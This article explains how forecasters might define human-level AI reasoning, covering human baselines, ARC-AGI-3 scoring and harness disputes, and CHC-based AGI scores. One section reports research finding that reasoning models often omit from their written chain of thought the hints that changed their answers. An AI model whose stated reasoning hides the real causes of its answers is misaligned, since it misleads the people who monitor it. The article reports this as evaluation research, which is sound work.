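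Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

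If most of the results hold up, a machine has solved many problems that specialists had not, which is a very clear demonstration of the product. The results still don't give a success rate, because OpenAI selected what to publish. Sutherland wants it to release the problems the model failed to solve as well. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, which can make a system look better than one that has to answer other people's questions.

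The release contains less evidence about the model's reasoning process. A proof that passes Lean is reasoning in the logician's sense, because every step follows from earlier ones, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Passing Lean doesn't show how the model found the proof. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups and didn't publish the prompts.

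Ruling out recall may also require knowing what the model had access to. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

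### Can the written reasoning serve as evidence?

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The steps clearly help, since reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on Apple's medium puzzles. But they may not accurately describe why the model gave its answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints about the answer that were added to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When the model didn't mention the hint, anyone reading the chain of thought would have missed one of the causes of the answer.

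A bias can also exist before the written reasoning begins. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models judging sources trusted claims with a respectable-sounding method even when the numbers made no sense. Four models that could answer with or without a chain of thought had this weakness in both modes, so the written reasoning neither caused the error nor corrected it.

A model's chain of thought sometimes indicates that it is recalling an answer. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict where people would expect a woman to look for a violin that had been moved while she was out. Between 46% and 62% of its chains of thought mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80 to 90% of people chose the original container. GPT-5 predicted that 80 to 85% would choose it, but only 59 to 71% did. Both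 the text and the error suggest that GPT-5 was drawing on a half-remembered result from similar experiments.

A chain of thought is better evidence when it reveals a shortcut than when it looks like sound reasoning. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing one of its steps and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

### Definitions a forecaster can use

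A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by defining reasoning as a product and making the tests hard to pass by recall. The definition should specify a class of problems, a range of lengths and how well the system must perform when the problems are reworded.

The class of problems could be planning puzzles, school arithmetic or research mathematics, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. The problems should be new and unpublished. A range of lengths prevents a system from qualifying on short problems alone, and reporting results for each band of lengths would reveal a collapse that an average might hide. Length here means the number of steps in a solution, whereas the *time horizon* uses the time skilled people need. Problems of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so people should attempt the problems in every band too.

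Robustness to rewording should be scored separately from accuracy. Suppose a system gets 90% of problems right in each of five wordings. It gets 90% right in all five if it fails the same problems every time, but only about 59% if its failures are independent.

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, shows that models can rank differently on consistency than on accuracy. It reports accuracy alongside a consistency score, which is lower when a model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on accuracy (74.3% to 70.7%) but lower on consistency (58% to 63%).

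A complete definition might read: "A system matches people at reasoning about scheduling if, on unpublished problems in each length band from 10 to 200 steps, it solves at least as many as the median person in a stated group. A problem counts as solved only if the answer is right in all five wordings, including one with an irrelevant clause." People must meet the same standard because rewording affects them too, as Wason's card experiments show.

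A forecaster who cares about the process can also require a written derivation that a checker can verify step by step. This would exclude lucky guesses and answers without an argument. A memorised proof would still pass, so the problems would also have to be new.

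## Choosing the people to compare with and the conditions of the test

If a machine must do as well as the median person in a group, someone still has to choose the group, which could be typical adults, members of a profession, top experts, the best person alive or a team. A forecaster can give "human-level" a reference point by naming the people and the conditions of the test. Majumdar argues that the term has no well-defined reference point because people vary so much in culture, education and access to tools, but this is true only when the people and conditions are left unstated.

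### From a typical adult to a team

The right comparison group depends on the forecast. Typical adults suit questions about general ability, since nobody is an expert at everything. A forecast of when software could replace accountants needs the median accountant, because most adults can't do an accountant's job. TED-AI uses the best professionals as its threshold. The best person alive is the right comparison for forecasts of discoveries that nobody else could make, but the baseline then depends on one person, who may not agree to take a test. A team is the natural comparison for work that no individual does alone, such as designing a computer chip.

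Whether a machine outperforms people on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can depend on whether it is compared with the average person or with a group's combined results. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, more than 400 untrained people tried these puzzles. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average human score as 60% and reports that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best machine score in 2026, about 95%, is far above the human average but below the group's combined score of 100%.

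A group can easily score 100% on a test even when none of its members comes close. If each of ten people has an independent 40% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it about 95% of the time. A test designer who removes the other 5% of puzzles can truthfully report that people can solve all the remaining ones.

### Making a human baseline

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that a surprising number of benchmarks claim to measure human-like performance without any data from people. It also found that people often disagreed with the official answers on several common benchmarks. A perfect score on those benchmarks can't be treated as the human level, because people wouldn't get one.

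*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that even large international school tests, such as PISA, underrepresent the world's variation in education, so a "human level" taken from them may be too high or too low. Burnell and colleagues limited their representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because many real situations require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling. This excludes many of the world's adults, so it probably makes the baseline harder for machines to match.

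If people's scores in the ten faculties of the DeepMind taxonomy followed a normal distribution and correlated at 0.5, roughly the average for human mental tests, only one adult in eleven would beat the sample's median in all ten. A machine that did so would have a more even set of strengths than most people. For the stricter standard, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

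The sample also has to be large enough. If two people out of ten solve a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who could solve it runs from about 6% to 51%. If 40 out of 200 solve it, the interval is about 15% to 26%. Samples of experts are usually much smaller, because experts are scarce and expensive.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. People and machines had the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant, but the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is a higher bar than a single expert's typical attempt. For example, if two experts each have an independent 50% chance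 of success, the better of their two attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

Payment affects the results too. In the human tests for ARC-AGI-3, participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few abandoned hard games and rushed through as many easy ones as possible, and the ARC Prize Foundation excluded their sessions. But without a bonus, people might have had little reason to persist with a hard game.

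Readers can judge a human baseline only if the testers describe it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how the developers recruited them, and how their test differed from the machine's. If developers have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

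### Conditions that change the result

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Which tools to allow depends on what the test is for. A history test no longer measures a machine's memory if the machine can search the internet, but banning search would make little sense in a test of whether it can do a historian's job.

The time and number of attempts allowed also affect the comparison. A machine with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of solving it within two attempts and 78% within three. People tested on ARC-AGI-3 got one attempt per game, while ARC-AGI-2 allowed two per puzzle. The required success rate is a separate choice, and it matters most for long tasks.

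Computing power can differ even more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes two ways of testing systems on ARC-AGI-3. Competition entries run offline for nine hours on a single graphics processor and play hidden games, while researchers can run the leading commercial models on the public games without those limits. A system's score in one setting is weak evidence of how it would score in the other.

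### How ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", so that players would have to learn from the game itself.

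Scores depend on how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring. For each level that a machine completes, the score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the machine took. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count.

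Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on levels 1, 3 and 4, takes twice as many actions on level 2, and never finishes level 5. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 4 + 0)/15, or about 57%. A machine can also earn up to 115% on a level by being more efficient than people, which can make up for a poor level elsewhere, although no game can count for more than 100%. (The paper's text gives this limit, but its printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%.)

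The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally used the second-best player's count, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice could make the baseline unfairly low. The switch and the new 115% limit together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

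A more serious objection is that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. In the public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

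The charge of p-hacking is too strong, since the foundation published both its selection rule and the data on the public games. But the objection is right that "humans can solve 100%" follows from how the foundation chose the games, and it is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given how many people failed to finish.

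The conditions also differed for people and machines. People had a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes per game, whereas the foundation stops machines once they take five times the human median number of actions on a level. It says this makes a negligible difference to scores, because a machine that slow could earn only 4% for the level. But a machine has to finish one level to reach the next, so stopping it could lower its score much more if it was about to work out how the game worked.

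Machines also receive the grid as text, while people see a picture. The foundation argues that this isn't what holds machines back. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3, although it still read the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that perception matters more than planning. The 97.1% result shows only that a model can do well with text in at least one game, and text may still be a handicap in others.

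### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same 55 semi-private games, a hidden set the foundation uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction.

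OpenAI's account of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the difference more clearly. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

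Astra's results varied with how much reasoning the testers told it to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column, so they come from different settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Preserved reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning switched off (bottom row), when the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. The way the harness handles long histories probably matters too.

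### Which score is fair to people?

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

There is a reasonable case for using 62.7% in comparisons with people too. The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so a machine with very little supporting software seems a fair match. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Outsiders can read the notes the model writes, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

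A minimal harness also helps keep the surrounding software from doing the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. The harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% in one game left it at 0% in another. The foundation concluded that handmade harnesses reflect how much human intelligence went into them, and its original policy excluded them from the official leaderboard.

The case for 99.9% is that people keep their memory between moves. The human testers didn't have to forget their plans after every action and reconstruct them from short notes. If they had, they would probably have done much worse, and few people would have attributed that to a lack of intelligence. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The adapter therefore doesn't contain a strategy for ARC-AGI-3, unlike the handmade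 harnesses.

Astra's 99.9% has the stronger case as the figure to compare with people, because people use their memory in the test and a machine's ordinary memory should count in the same way. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, because Astra scored it on the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead.

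The choice of people matters here as much as the choice of harness. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones for people as well as machines, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them. Astra therefore probably beats the average tester with either harness. The result depends on the harness only when Astra is compared with a stricter baseline, the median person who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page.

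Later models show a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the Standard harness, at 81.2%, so the harness can also change which model comes first.

### What a solved game costs

Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. People completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each solved game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. Astra's cost per game was roughly ten times that, though people would cost more per solved game on the harder semi-private games.

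ARC Prize also gives a human cost that counts only the electricity needed to power a brain, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. Pay is the better measure for a forecast about jobs, because employers pay people for their time. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so a system with Astra's costs would fail that condition on these games.

### Choices to write down

A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by settling the following points before anyone runs the test. The defaults suit a forecast about general ability, and the last column lists reasons to depart from them.

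| Choice | Default | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Representative adults with upper secondary education | For an occupation, use people who do that job |
| Level | The median of everyone who tried, including those who failed | For discoveries or top-level research, use leading experts |
| Sample size | A few hundred people | If experts are scarce, use fewer and publish every score |
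| Instructions and tools | The same for people and machines | To forecast job performance, give each their usual tools |
| Harness | The developer's ordinary memory settings, with nothing written for the test | To rank models, use one harness for all of them |
| Time | The same limit for both, long enough that few people run out | If the real task has a deadline, use that |
| Attempts | One, on problems that neither has seen | If retries are cheap in practice, give both the same number |
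| Cost | No limit, but report the cost per solved task | To forecast the replacement of workers, set the limit at their pay |

A forecast should specify the version of the test harness as well as its name. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation planned to publish official scores from a single minimal setup, but by September it was publishing them from two. A forecast from March that referred only to "the official ARC-AGI-3 score" would now have two possible answers.

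## Task categories taken from psychology, and how to combine the scores

A forecaster who has chosen the people and the test conditions still needs a list of tasks. One source is psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century sorting mental tasks into abilities such as memory and reasoning. A machine tested this way gets one score for each ability, and someone then has to decide which combinations of scores count as human level.

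### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory has three layers. The top layer is *g*, the general factor in people's test scores. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span, the number of items someone can repeat after hearing them once.

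Psychologists arrived at these groups through factor analysis. If people who do well on one short-term memory test also do better on others than *g* would predict, that suggests a separate broad ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and notes that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have moved towards it since the late 1990s.

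The theory is also older than the dispute about AGI. Aguilera Briones counts this in its favour, because a developer can't quietly drop a domain that its model fails. But AI researchers chose the weights and the machine versions of the tests much later, so those choices don't share the theory's independence.

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, a limitation that matters more when testing machines than when testing people. If every adult had some ability to the same degree, factor analysis of their test scores would not detect it, even if machines lacked it completely.

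### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They turned CHC's broad abilities into ten domains, with help from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers. McGrew had listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

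Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The weights are equal because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems might deserve a higher weight, because it strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same link may not hold for AI.

| Domain | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
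|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in school exams on science, history and society | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Write an essay, find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a short list, answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
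| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Solve a maze, spot a physically impossible video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

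Most of the 30-point gain came from mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing. Vision and hearing added ten points, because GPT-4 could neither see nor hear in these tests. GPT-5 gained nothing on speed, although it reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. Those three skills count for one point each, and the other seven points are for tasks such as reacting quickly and comparing images, at which it was too slow.

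One of the two memory domains covers storing new information, and the other covers retrieving what the model already knows. GPT-5 got no points for storage because it couldn't reliably retain anything from one session to the next. For retrieval, it got four of six points for fluency, such as naming many examples quickly, and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

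### How the tests award points

Many of the points depend on pass marks. In science, for example, a model gets both available points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. Proficiency means scoring a 5, the top mark, on American Advanced Placement exams. A 5 often puts a student in the top fifth of test takers.

The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Testers present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. On each version, a model earns no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points from the 90th percentile up. A model at the 89th percentile on both versions gets two of the four possible points, and improving by one percentile on both would double its score.

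These pass marks make the standard much higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. To get every point, one person would need top exam marks in several subjects, some multivariable calculus and a 90th-percentile score on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. A machine could therefore beat the median graduate in all ten domains and still fall short of AGI by this definition.

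The definition is also a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed benchmark, so anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish their own estimate. This makes the definition harder to saturate, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score of 57% probably understates what the best current systems can do, especially on visual puzzles. But in August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

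At least one forecast covers this exact target. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. GPT-4o had scored 38.8% on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, and GPT-5 had scored 59.7%. The exception was long-term storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. When AI Frontiers reposted their article, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

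### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide the mind into ten parts, but the two lists only partly overlap. Eight of their parts are building blocks: perception, generation (producing output such as text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (planning, holding back unhelpful responses and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several building blocks at once.

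The procedure has three stages. Testers assess the machine on unpublished tasks, collect human scores on the same tasks, and compare the two sets of scores in a profile. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a machine may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer.

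| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the categories | Factor analysis of human test scores | Experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computer models |
| Mathematics, reading and writing | Two domains, worth 20% | No faculty of their own |
| Attention and metacognition | No domain of their own | One faculty each |
| Speed | One domain, worth 10% | Reported for every task, but not a faculty |
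| Comparison with people | Mostly pass marks set in advance | Percentile in a sample that took the same tests |
| Result | A profile and a total | A profile |
| Scores so far | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Hypothetical systems only |

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This choice affects forecasts because a model that answered every question correctly but slowly could lose up to ten points on the Hendrycks scale, which includes speed. Running the same model on faster chips would recover some of those points without making it any better at thinking.

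The two groups also treat workarounds differently. A model that can't store new memories may appear to remember a project because its developer feeds the whole history into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive, breaks down over weeks of work, and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Burnell and colleagues assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so. A model with good note-taking software could therefore pass DeepMind's memory tests even though Hendrycks and colleagues would still consider its memory defective.

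The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a third list in 2025, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. It has nine scales, including language, creativity, social interaction and two for physical skills. Each runs from level 1 to level 5, which represents full human equivalence. The OECD's experts rated the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The levels are described in words, which suits governments that want a rough idea of what machines can do. They are unsuitable for averaging, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

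### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

The main objection to this approach is that psychologists validated their tests on people. When a person does badly on Raven's matrices, the most likely reason is that they couldn't find the rule, but a model's score also depends on how well it perceives the puzzle. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When given the same puzzles in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic sharply reduced models' scores.

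Personality and attitude questionnaires provide a more worrying example. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The result shows that a test made for people can fail to measure what it is named for when a machine takes it. It doesn't show that ability tests fail too, because these questionnaires cover attitudes, not abilities.

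The categories may not carry over to language models either. CHC's broad abilities are patterns in how people differ. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor in language models, but found only one. The missing abilities may appear in a more varied set of tests, but we can't assume that a model's visual processing score sums up its vision as well as a person's score sums up theirs.

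Defenders reply that the frameworks measure what a system achieves, not how it does so. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of AGI, makes this the first of its six principles for defining AGI. On this view, if a machine can solve a test's puzzles, it doesn't matter that it uses different processes from people.

The reply works only for tasks that someone has tested. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes using a score to describe what happened on a particular test from using it to predict, which requires evidence from new cases. "The model solved 180 of these 200 puzzles" is a description and needs no theory of what goes on inside the model. "The model reasons as well as people" is a claim about problems nobody has given it yet. Decades of research justify moving from description to prediction for people,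 but researchers have to collect that evidence separately for machines, and perhaps again for each new family of models.

Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to show how weakness in a faculty affects real work, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Morris and colleagues, despite their first principle, warn that many human tests may lack construct validity for computers.

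### Rating what each task demands

One way to get that evidence is to rate the tasks as well as the machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning it takes or how specialised the knowledge is. A language model reads each question and rates it on every scale, where 0 means no demand. A question about a rare disease might get a high rating for knowledge and a low one for reasoning, while a logic puzzle would get the reverse.

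Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If that level is 3.5 for reasoning, the model should usually answer questions rated 2 and usually fail questions rated 5. Because ability and demand are in the same units, a forecaster can rate a task that no machine has attempted and estimate whether a given model could do it.

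Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. The better evidence is that predictions based on the demand scales beat those from other statistical methods, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

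This partly answers the objection about validity, since a scale that predicts success on new tasks is useful even if it doesn't correspond to any human faculty. But the models came from a short period and the tasks were text questions. A forecast for 2035 would assume that the ratings still predict success for systems built quite differently, which researchers would have to keep checking. The method also predicts only what existing models can do, so a forecaster still needs to estimate how quickly models' abilities will rise.

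### Averages, weakest links and zeros

A forecaster who wants one date has to combine the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten percentages, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term storage would score 90%, though they acknowledge it would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

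Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that a complex system can be limited by its weakest part. He replaces the arithmetic mean with the generalised mean:

*Mₚ* = [(1/*n*) Σ *sᵢᵖ*]^(1/*p*)

where *sᵢ* is the score in domain *i*, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the harmonic mean at −1, and the lowest single score as *p* goes to minus infinity. For a machine with scores of 100 and 25 in two domains, these four rules give 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

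GPT-5's ten percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The second column below applies each rule to that profile, and the other two show what would happen if only the zero for long-term storage changed:

| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 39% | 54% |
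| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. Raising the storage score from 0% to 1% then adds 39 points to the mean, far more than raising it from 1% to 30% does. This would be reasonable if the tests could reliably distinguish 0% from 1%, but they are scored in steps of 10% of a domain, so a zero means only that the model didn't earn the first 10%. The stricter rules therefore depend heavily on a difference that the tests can't measure.

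Fourati avoids choosing one value of *p* by averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. His average is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, based on an earlier version of the profile in which GPT-5's ordinary total was 58%. To keep the formula from breaking down, he replaces zeros with a floor of about a millionth of full marks, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact value is zero. If the floor were 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and his average would rise by half, to about 36%.

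He also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored only about 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of ten domains aren't in the same units, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence. By 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 95%, and it would be strange to conclude from this that the best models' integrated score was also close to 95%.

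But Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean can hide a disabling weakness, and how much this matters for a forecast depends on the threshold. A model that scores 57% could have zero in four domains, and one that scores 90% could still have zero in one. To score above 95%, a model needs more than half marks in every domain, because half marks in one would bring the total down to 95% even if the other nine were perfect. Khoja's forecast therefore rules out a model that scores zero in memory storage, but not one that scores 60% there. If the threshold were 100%, all the rules for combining scores would give the same result.

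Burnell and colleagues' stricter profiles work like a minimum, since a system that beats the human median in nine faculties but falls below it in the tenth doesn't qualify. That suits a forecast about machines that can do anything a person can. For tracking progress from year to year, the minimum is nearly useless, because improvements outside the weakest area don't change it. A forecaster could combine an average with a minimum by asking, for example, when a model will first average above 90% with no domain below 70%.

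The total score depends on the weights as well as the rule for combining scores. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the Hendrycks total, and GPT-5 averages 97% on them and 40% on the other seven domains. GPT-5 would score 68% if those three domains made up half the total and 46% if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable, and CHC theory doesn't determine which weights to use.

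### Levels of AGI and the meaning of "most tasks"

Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI replace the single score with a grid of performance and breadth. Performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. Breadth is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

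| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing the work online |
| 1. Emerging | At least that of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
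| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

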